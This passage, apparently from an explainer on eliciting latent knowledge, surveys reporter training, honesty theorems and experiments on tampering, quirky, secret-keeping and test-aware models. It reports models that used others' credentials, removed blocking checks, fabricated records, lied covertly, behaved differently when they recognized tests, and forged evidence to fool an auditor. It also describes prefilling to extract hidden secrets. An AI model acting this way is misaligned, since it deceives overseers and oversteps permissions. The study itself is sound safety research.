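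The strategy fails only if some kinds of theft go unlabeled and training doesn't reliably produce the direct translator. If people could label all 200 kinds, a reporter that fit the labels would report thefts of every kind. If training reliably produced the direct translator, the missing labels would do no harm, because a direct translator also reports thefts that nobody could have labeled. Without that reliability, even a few unlabeled kinds of theft are dangerous, because the vault AI's search may find exactly those.

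### Imitating people who have the best help

The most worrying reporter that fits the labels is the assisted human simulator, which would miss any attack that the assistants failed to explain. Many entries in the ELK contest proposed AI assistants or debates to expose human simulators, but the Alignment Research Center already takes this assisted kind into account. It concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to select, or might always be right, and in either case the strategy would still work.

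The better amplification works, the less developers can count on imitating assisted people being slow. In the earlier example of amplification, answering one hard question took a million simple ones, and a reporter that worked through them all would be far slower than one that looked up the diamond's location. But amplification also trains an assistant to give the team's answer directly. If that training succeeds, the assistant imitates the team quickly, and the reporter could do the same.

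Complexity has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center points out that it helps only if it matters for predicting the labels. People might need months of debates and experiments to understand 40 new exploits, but a reporter could fit the labels with 40 short descriptions of what people learned.

The simulator would always be right if assistance helped people understand everything the predictor knows that a harmful plan could use. That may be true of some systems, but developers couldn't confirm it from the labels, which contain only what the assisted people already understand.

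### Extrapolating to better overseers

Some contest entrants proposed training a reporter on answers from a series of increasingly good overseers, $H(1),\dots,H(N)$, in the hope that it would extrapolate from them to the truth. The risk was that the reporter would learn to answer like $H(M)$, with $M$ larger than $N$ but still too small to reach the truth. Marking each label with its place in the series was one way to make this failure harder.

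*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested the marking idea on a small scale. A language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale $s$. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned $s$ points, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator had $s=0$, which was below the training range. Its false agreement rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The model learned to use the descriptions in six of nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

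The model didn't have to extrapolate far, though. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so training already favored the right behavior. By contrast, an overseer who understood the transistor attack would give answers that no earlier overseer had rewarded.

The study's other experiment comes closer to this. The researchers trained a model only on politically slanted responses, each marked with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the marks. The original model, before this training, was even-handed 82.0% of the time. The marks therefore recovered part of an ability the model already had. This is encouraging if a reporter starts out with some tendency to be honest, but it is little evidence that a reporter could acquire that tendency from the labels.

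### Simulated vaults and a series of predictors

A reporter might translate directly in simulated vaults and imitate AI-assisted people everywhere else. It would fit the labels from both simulated and real vaults, so training on a million more simulated thefts wouldn't penalize it.

This mixed reporter isn't inevitable. If the predictor represents simulated and real rooms the same way, using one method for both is simpler than two. If it represents them differently, an honest reporter needs a separate translation for real rooms, and adding a human simulator may be easier than learning that translation.

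Another proposal, which won prizes, would keep the reporter honest by changing it gradually. Developers train a series of predictors $M_1,\dots,M_N$, each slightly more capable than the last, with reporters $R_1,\dots,R_N$. Direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about a very simple predictor, so $R_1$ has a good chance of being honest. Developers then reward each later reporter for being a small modification of the previous one.

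Some invented numbers show the appeal. Suppose that describing a human simulator takes 2,000 bits, and that updating an honest reporter for the next predictor takes 50. After 100 updates, the honest reporter has accumulated 5,000 bits of changes, so training from scratch might well produce the simulator. But if training updates the existing reporter at each step, staying honest takes 50 bits and switching to the simulator takes 2,000, so the reporter stays honest. The Alignment Research Center relates this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a bigger change.

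The counterexample is a predictor that starts using a second model of the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor might first track gliders and other objects, then also simulate individual cells and average the two forecasts. The cells could start with a weight of 1%, so the forecasts would change smoothly, but the honest reporter would suddenly need a complete translation for cells. If that took 3,000 bits, adding a human simulator for this part of the predictor would be the smaller change. The reporter would then answer honestly about whatever the predictor represents as objects and give the answers a person would give about the rest. As the cells gained weight, the dishonest part would matter more.

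A predictor that used both methods might need a way to convert between cells and gliders, which the reporter could reuse. The Alignment Research Center replies that in the hardest cases the predictor would gain more by improving its model of cells. That is an assumption about an imagined predictor, so the proposal could still work for real ones if their ways of representing the world change gradually.

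### What the 2026 theorems prove

These counterexamples all describe particular predictors and reporters. Friedl and colleagues state the problem in general terms, which makes it clearer what a solution would have to change.

An agent here is a rule that determines how an AI answers under every possible set of conditions. A training strategy consists of a score, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. The score can depend only on things the developers observe, and the data can come only from a limited set of conditions, $\mathcal S$.

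Honesty means reporting one's best guess. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $o$ is everything the AI observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr_{A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every other answer }\hat y$$

where $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest when he repeats one of their rare mistakes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that when an AI is capable enough, and its observations are enough to determine the fact, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty, which is why correct labels are worth having at all.

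The difficulty appears outside the training data. In their main example, an AI learns to say whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer scores its answers. The engineer judges every training program correctly. Later, the AI sees programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Let $D$ be the AI's answer, $E$ the engineer's verdict, and $y^*$ the most probable truth given what the AI observes. Two different goals could explain good performance in training:

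$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \tilde U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the conditions in $\mathcal S$, the engineer is never wrong, so the same answers score highest on both objectives. On the subtle programs, $E$ and $y^*$ differ. An AI that pursued $\tilde U$ everywhere would answer perfectly in training but call flawed programs correct afterwards.

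Theorem 5.2, the general result mentioned earlier, shows that a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally on $\mathcal S$ may produce this AI. The evaluator doesn't have to be a person, so the theorem also covers operators with AI assistants, as long as the team as a whole would make a mistake somewhere outside the training conditions.

"Indifferent" here means only that, for all the developers know, the algorithm might output either agent. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because one of those agents is the dishonest AI. The theorem rules out a guarantee of an honest reporter, but a method could still produce one in 99 runs out of 100.

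Developers could look for evaluators who never err under any conditions, but that seems hopeless for sophisticated sensor tampering. Alternatively, they could give training a reason to prefer honest agents. Dropping the assumption that people and the AI use the same variables would not help, because a mismatch between their ontologies only makes the problem harder.

Theorem 5.1 covers mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. In symbols, there must be some conditions in $\mathcal S$ and some question for which

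$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid o)\;\neq\;\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o)$$

so that the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Every agent that achieves the highest possible score under those conditions is then dishonest. The theorem also requires, among other things, that the AI's answer affect nothing except its own score.

Suppose the engineer overlooks 30% of a certain kind of bug at random. The AI's best guess about his verdict is still "incorrect", so the AI earns the most reward by answering honestly. If he overlooks 70%, the AI earns more by calling these programs correct. If he overlooks only 30%, but always in files longer than 1,000 lines, the AI earns more by answering dishonestly about long files.

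Both theorems ignore the computation needed to reach an answer, because Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model. Two reporters that earn the same score in their framework could need very different amounts of computation, and that difference might lead training to favor the honest one.

### Making imitation more expensive than honesty

Developers can add a penalty for computation to the reporter's loss:

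$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,C$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation the reporter uses, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the loss. If two reporters fit the labels equally well, the one that uses less computation has the lower total loss.

Honesty may take less computation when the predictor is small, since a direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the lookup can take a lot of computation in a large predictor. Suppose that simulating a person takes a million operations, and that the direct translator has to examine one in every million of the predictor's variables, at one operation each. With $10^{10}$ variables, the direct translator needs only 10,000 operations, far fewer than the simulation, but with $10^{13}$ it needs ten million, which is ten times as many.

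Hard scenarios could reverse this. Take the exploit that leaves signs only in one of 161,700 combinations of vulnerabilities, and suppose that a simulator needs 1,000 operations to check each combination. The totals become

$$\begin{aligned}\text{human simulator:}\quad & 161{,}700\times 1{,}000\approx 1.6\times 10^{8}\\ \text{direct translator:}\quad & 10^{13}\times 10^{-6}=10^{7}\end{aligned}$$

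The direct translator now needs about one-sixteenth as much computation. The predictor already had to find the right combination to forecast the footage, and the penalty doesn't count that computation against the reporter.

This suggests that AI assistants could help without having to teach people unknown physics, by designing scenarios that are easy to label for whoever staged them but take enormous effort to work out from the footage. Christiano and colleagues would include such cases in practice, but in 2021 they had no good method for creating them and expected to rely on highly skilled people.

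Their counterexample is that the training cases may not be hard enough, or may be hard for both reporters, like the encrypted text discussed earlier. The simulator may also find shortcuts. For instance, it could read from the predictor which combination the plan uses, then work out what a person would conclude about that combination alone. This might take little more than the original million operations, which is again fewer than the direct translator needs. Such a reporter would catch every staged theft but would still judge an unfamiliar attack as a person would.

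Hiding random parts of the footage also makes imitation harder, because the simulator then has to guess which clues the labeler saw. The Alignment Research Center answers that a modified simulator can give the best guess under this uncertainty. It can even account for developers including only cases where the labeler was confident.

The effect of a speed penalty also depends on how computation is measured. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, the claim that a speed penalty always favors reusing the predictor's work depends on penalizing depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A reporter that combines ten million values in pairs needs only 24 such steps, so a depth penalty on the direct translator would be small. However, a simulator could also check all 161,700 combinations in parallel, and the hard scenario would then lose most of its effect. Developers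 would need puzzles whose steps depend on each other.

### Charging for the predictor's work and checking for consistency

A variant of the penalty also counts the computation the predictor had to do before the reporter could read the result. In the earlier example of the robber whose fake screen later rips, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the footage will reveal the theft, so its penalty is larger.

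But the predictor can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Christiano and colleagues imagine a very competent robber who first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack succeeds, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, although it has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers at this point saves computation and reports that the diamond is safe.

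Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across many situations. In the example of repeated memory access, the predictor forecasts safe-looking footage half the time. The human simulator gives tampering and a real rescue a probability of about 25% each, but gives almost no chance to both happening. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The strong negative correlation arises because a person needs only one explanation for the footage, and it would look suspicious to anyone who examined many answers together.

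To hide such patterns, a dishonest reporter would have to process other situations before answering about this one. That could make honesty the most computationally efficient way to stay consistent. But the reporter might find the likely errors in human beliefs with a model only twice the size of a person's. If the predictor is a trillion times that size, even using the smaller model many times could take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues think this objection is far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

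Even a partial advantage for direct translation could be useful. The reporter with the lowest loss might translate directly in some cases and use dishonest shortcuts in others. Developers could then try to separate the working translation from the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues suggested doing this with imitative generalization, in which people would search for a translation and a set of shortcuts that together achieve a low total loss, then keep only the translation. The researchers considered it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to make this possible.

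### Training several reporters

If Christiano and colleagues had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters rather than rely on a single penalty. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any of the reporters reported tampering.

They expect most reporters that fit the labels but fail elsewhere to fail as human simulators do, by reporting that all is well. An alarm from a single reporter is therefore informative even if the others disagree. Suppose that each of ten reporters independently has a 20% chance of being honest. The chance that at least one is honest is

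$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

whereas the chance that a majority are honest is only about 0.6%. Some contest entrants proposed selecting reporters that agree with the rest, and these numbers suggest why that could backfire. The Alignment Research Center notes that if training prefers human simulators, agreement will tend to favor them further.

The calculation depends heavily on the reporters being independent. If all ten are dishonest for the same reason, such as a predictor so large that translating it takes a lot of computation, training ten hardly improves on training one. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the reporters to differ in as many ways as possible. They would vary the network designs, the training algorithms, and the penalties, including one on reporters that would work equally well with many predictors. This penalty would target human simulators, which use only the forecast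 footage and so work with many predictors, while a direct translator depends on the details of one.

The training data should vary too. Some reporters would train on a small set of very carefully made labels, others on labels from people likely to make different mistakes, and others on the most deceptive scenarios available. Some would also train on data left out of the predictor's training.

Under this rule, if each reporter wrongly objects to 1% of safe plans, ten independent reporters will together reject almost 10% of them. That is tolerable when the vault AI can propose another plan. The problem would be much worse if developers rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing, because an alarm would then no longer be good evidence of tampering. Ten reporters would also double the resources the original AI needs, using the earlier figures of 100 units for a predictor and 10 for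 a reporter.

Christiano and colleagues think these measures could plausibly work in practice for straightforward cases. They expect the measures will almost certainly fail for large models that do their own internal search or learning, because such a model may contain further models whose knowledge the reporter would also have to extract.

With more time, they would test each method against overseers whose knowledge they had kept out of training. For example, developers could train a reporter only on the 100 vulnerabilities that unassisted people understand, then ask it about thefts that exploit the 40 that people learned about from their assistants. A reporter that missed those thefts would probably be simulating unassisted people. One that caught them could be a direct translator, or a simulator that knows 170 vulnerabilities and would still miss the last 30.

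## Experiments with planted facts and AI-built scenarios

Testing a reporter on knowledge missing from its training labels requires someone who knows the right answers. Since 2023, researchers have met this requirement by planting facts. They build a situation or a model around a known fact, train a reporter on labels that omit it, and check whether the reporter still reports it.

### A vault written in Python

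*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into thousands of short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond. A protector takes up to four actions and a robber up to five, and the program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains, and earlier changes to the vault fake the shine and the printout, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

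The researchers wrote 29 kinds of simple action that never cause a false reading and 76 harder kinds that can. The 5,000 trusted training examples used only the simple ones, so their measurements were always right. Another 20,000 examples could include tampering. In 10,000 of these, every measurement was positive, but the diamond was missing in 2,000 of those. The researchers could look up the truth in the program, but they didn't use it to train the reporters they were testing.

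The researchers first trained a model, the predictor, to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways to turn it into a reporter, and scored each resulting reporter by how often it rated a real diamond above a faked one. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reporter.

One of the better methods used examples in which the measurements disagreed. If the printout shows a diamond but the hardness is wrong, somebody has probably tampered with the printout. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can learn what tampering looks like from such cases without anyone labeling them. This is similar to the earlier idea of comparing a perfect plan with a slightly different one that visibly fails.

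Roger and colleagues also built three other datasets, with mixed results:

| What the reporter had to judge | Trusted examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is in the vault | Programs with simple actions only | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story really earns its target profit | Stories in simple language | The best method helped but stayed far from perfect |
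| Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | A limited set of conditions | The best method helped but stayed well below a reporter trained on the truth |
| Whether a computer function is correct | Functions of up to four lines | No method closed much of the gap |

The stories are an early case of an AI both creating and labeling scenarios. GPT-4 wrote them, including some in which the fictional AI fools an auditor with a forged bank website. It also predicted what the auditor would find and supplied the answers treated as true. This made labels easy to produce, but if GPT-4 misread a story, its error was also treated as true.

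The most worrying result from the stories was that some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the harder ones, meaning they usually rated a faked profit above a real one. Their training examples contained no tampering, but they still learned a signal that misled them there. A reporter trained on the true answers for the harder stories was almost perfect. Those labels accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which supports the operator strategy in cases where people can get them.

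### Answering as Alice or as Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a reporter can see through a model's own false answers, rather than the faked measurements used in the vault programs. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In an arithmetic task, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it would accept 31 + 25 = 66 and reject 31 + 25 = 56. Using eight base models and 12 such tasks, they made 96 "quirky" models.

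The reporter was a linear probe on the activations in one layer of the network. It was trained on Alice's questions, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so it could learn to track either. On Bob's questions, the two answers differ. This setup reproduces the vault problem on a small scale, with the model's output in place of the human simulator's answer.

When the probes trained on Alice's questions of all difficulties, the best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. The researchers then made the test harder by training only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the share recovered was

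$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

or 75% before rounding. This is a strong result for such a simple reporter, and the share tended to rise with the ability of the base model. But a score of 0.79 still means ranking a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time.

Most of the shortfall came from the reporter, because the model's activations contained the knowledge. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98% of the difference.

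How well a probe tracked the truth depended heavily on its layer. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth whatever name was in the question, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A developer with no labels for Bob's questions couldn't tell from the training score which kind of probe they had. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did almost as well on the training questions as the best layer's probe. This rule needs no examples from Bob, but nobody knows whether it would pick the right layer in a much larger network.

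The share that the best method recovered also varied by task, from 40% to 92%, excluding two tasks in which the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes. Two methods look for answers that are consistent under negation, so they need hardly any labels and can train on questions nobody can label. When the researchers let them train on all the questions, including the hard ones, the share they recovered fell from 54% to 15% for one and to 36% for the other. Varying the wording of the questions almost eliminated these two methods' success with one of the base models, while the probes trained on labels mostly kept working.

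The probes were also used to raise an alarm without giving an answer. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It may have been responding partly to the change of name, because it still scored well above chance on tasks where the models barely behaved differently for Bob.

Quirky models are still used as a test, and *MechELK* (2026) includes them among its three benchmarks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) starts from the finding that probes can recover correct answers, but replaces the external reporter with a second persona, trained inside the model, that reveals what the model knows.

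### Models trained to keep a secret

Bob's answers are wrong, but the quirky models were not trained to conceal anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets. One group hints at a secret word without ever saying it. Another gives advice that fits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt and never reveals them.

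In the first two groups, the secret never appears in the training data or the prompts. The model has to infer it from which answers get a low loss, much as a predictor infers from footage that a robber is present. The researchers also checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, they asked the models in the first group to give hints about any word they liked, to see whether they would choose the secret one. Without such a check, a reporter could fail only because the model had never learned the secret.

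Cywiński and colleagues extracted the secrets most effectively by beginning the model's reply themselves, with words such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish the sentence. Tools that examined the activations also helped, but less. The models had been trained to refuse direct questions, but apparently this did little to stop them from completing a sentence. The method may not work for the vault, because a predictor that has learned how transistors fail from footage alone may be unable to put that knowledge into words.

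### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is the closest thing so far to the reporter Christiano and colleagues describe. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after a passage. None came from a model with a planted secret, so the later tests were very different from the training data.

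Training the reporter took 10 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. If reporters for stronger models also need this little computation, that requirement would not keep a method from being competitive.

The oracles beat the earlier methods that look inside a model, but their accuracy was often low:

| Planted knowledge | Activation oracle | Comparison |
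|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using activations |
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using activations |
| Invented biographies, open models | about 14% | about 5% without oracle training |
| Invented biographies, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | no clear gain from adding more kinds of training data |

For one of the three kinds of secret, asking the model in a clever way still worked better than reading its activations. In a fourth test, the oracle helped an auditing system identify the harmful advice a model had been trained to give, such as risky financial tips. The oracle did about as well as a more laborious method.

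Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and have no training in expressing uncertainty. An owner who asked an oracle about the diamond would get an equally fluent answer whether or not the oracle had found anything. Calibration may matter more than average accuracy for a safety decision, because an owner could reject any plan for which a well-calibrated reporter reported low confidence in its answer.

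The low scores for the biographies have at least two possible explanations. The oracle may have failed to read the model's knowledge, or the model may have stored it in a form useful for only one kind of question, in which case even a perfect direct translator might have had little to translate. The second explanation is plausible because of how the models answered questions themselves. The researchers had trained them on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favorite food, and they recalled over 80% of these facts when asked open questions but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

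The biographies also guard against text inversion, in which an oracle could reconstruct the text the other model was reading and then answer from that text alone, as any reader would. An oracle that relied on this would closely resemble a human simulator. In the biography test, the text contained only a name, so reconstructing it wouldn't reveal anyone's favorite food. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. A test for the vault would likewise have to ask about something nobody could work out from the footage and the actions.

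### When an AI writes the test

Planting secrets by hand is slow, and people tend to test for failures they have already thought of. AI developers now have other models do much of this work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds, and use the result to design the next attempt. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. When the agents find a failure that existing tests miss, researchers validate it and turn it into a fixed test for later models.

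Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom also use one model to write and run test conversations and another to score the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates the settings of real use.

These systems can stage many situations for the vault with little effort, but their labels usually describe conduct, such as whether a reply was deceptive or an action went beyond the user's instructions. Developers can compare a judge model's labels with those of human judges. Close agreement would make the tool more useful, but it would show only that the model labels a transcript as people would after reading the same transcript. The judge model is therefore in the observer's position, while the reporter's training needs labels from someone with the operator's knowledge.

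OpenAI checks whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevented them from finishing a task. If the testers deleted a file that the task needs, they can compare the model's account with that fact. An auditor agent could stage thousands of such obstacles and record each one as it did so. Developers could then use the records as labels for a reporter, provided they took them from the environment and not from the auditor's account.

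This would still produce scenarios much like those operators can already stage. A missing file is easy to understand, even if a person would never have thought to delete that one. Automated auditors therefore help most with the problem of the hundred camera vulnerabilities, where people understand the concepts but lack the time to try every combination.

### Models that recognize a staged situation

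All of these experiments assume that what happens in a test also happens outside it. That assumption is getting weaker because models increasingly notice when a situation is artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

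It isn't always clear in which direction this distorts a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which training reduced the rate of covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they recognized the test, a possibility that OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges.

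A more recent study found the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar real use. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Yet they respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

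This seems to be because many models misjudged the test's purpose. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect warnings did so 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but the result makes it harder to correct for test awareness by assuming that models behave worse in real life.

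A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it recognizes a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. In 2026, AISI found no spontaneous attempts by two Claude models to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

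A reporter could be affected even without goals or any interest in passing a test. Suppose that operators stage thefts only on weekday mornings, when a safety engineer is in the building. The predictor already has to represent the time and the engineer to forecast the footage. A reporter could then use the direct translation on weekday mornings and a human simulation at other times, and it would match every label. Simulated vaults have the same problem, but in a real building it can arise from any consistent difference between staged and ordinary events.

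Operators could respond by staging thefts at random times and leaving the usual signs of a staged theft around on ordinary days. OpenAI tries something similar by restarting real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having another model simulate the software tools' responses. Even then, small inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial, and an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next. Operators would therefore have to put more work into disguising scenarios as they put more into explaining new knowledge.

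### Testing for knowledge that no experimenter has

People can easily state every planted fact in these experiments, such as a word, a sum or a missing diamond. Mallen and colleagues relate their design to sandwiching, in which a method may use help only from people who know less than the model, while experts who know more than the model check the results. This is a sensible way to imitate the future problem today, but it stops being possible once no expert knows more than the model about the question.

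Until then, a failed test provides more information than a passed one. Suppose that a developer gives even odds that a reporter is a direct translator. Suppose also that a direct translator would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and that an assisted human simulator would pass it 40% of the time, because people could have worked out some of the planted facts. The chance that the reporter is a direct translator then becomes

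$$\text{after a pass: } \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.40}\approx 0.70 \qquad\qquad \text{after a failure: } \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.60}\approx 0.08$$

Passing ten more tests of the same kind might add little, because a simulator with enough information to pass one would probably pass the others. It would be more informative to test on knowledge kept out of the labels, as in the earlier example of the 40 newer vulnerabilities. No number of correct answers can guarantee honesty elsewhere, but developers can make the dishonest explanations less and less likely.

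Some facts that nobody knows today will be discovered later. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune. Astronomers calculated its position to within about one degree from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Developers could similarly record a reporter's answers to open questions in physics or biology and wait for laboratories to settle them. If the reporter was right about many things nobody knew when it was trained, it would be hard to explain as a simulator of its trainers. But settling the questions could take years, and developers would probably have replaced the predictor by then. They would also never get an answer about an attack that corrupts every later inspection.

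Experimenters can already measure whether a reporter makes the same mistakes as people. Mallen and colleagues point out that a reporter no more accurate than the people it helps can still be useful if its errors differ from theirs. If inspectors miss one theft in ten and a reporter independently misses one in five, only one theft in fifty gets past both. A human simulator would add no protection because it would miss the same thefts as the inspectors. Developers could therefore plant facts that they know will mislead the people who supply the labels, and count how often the reporter is misled too.
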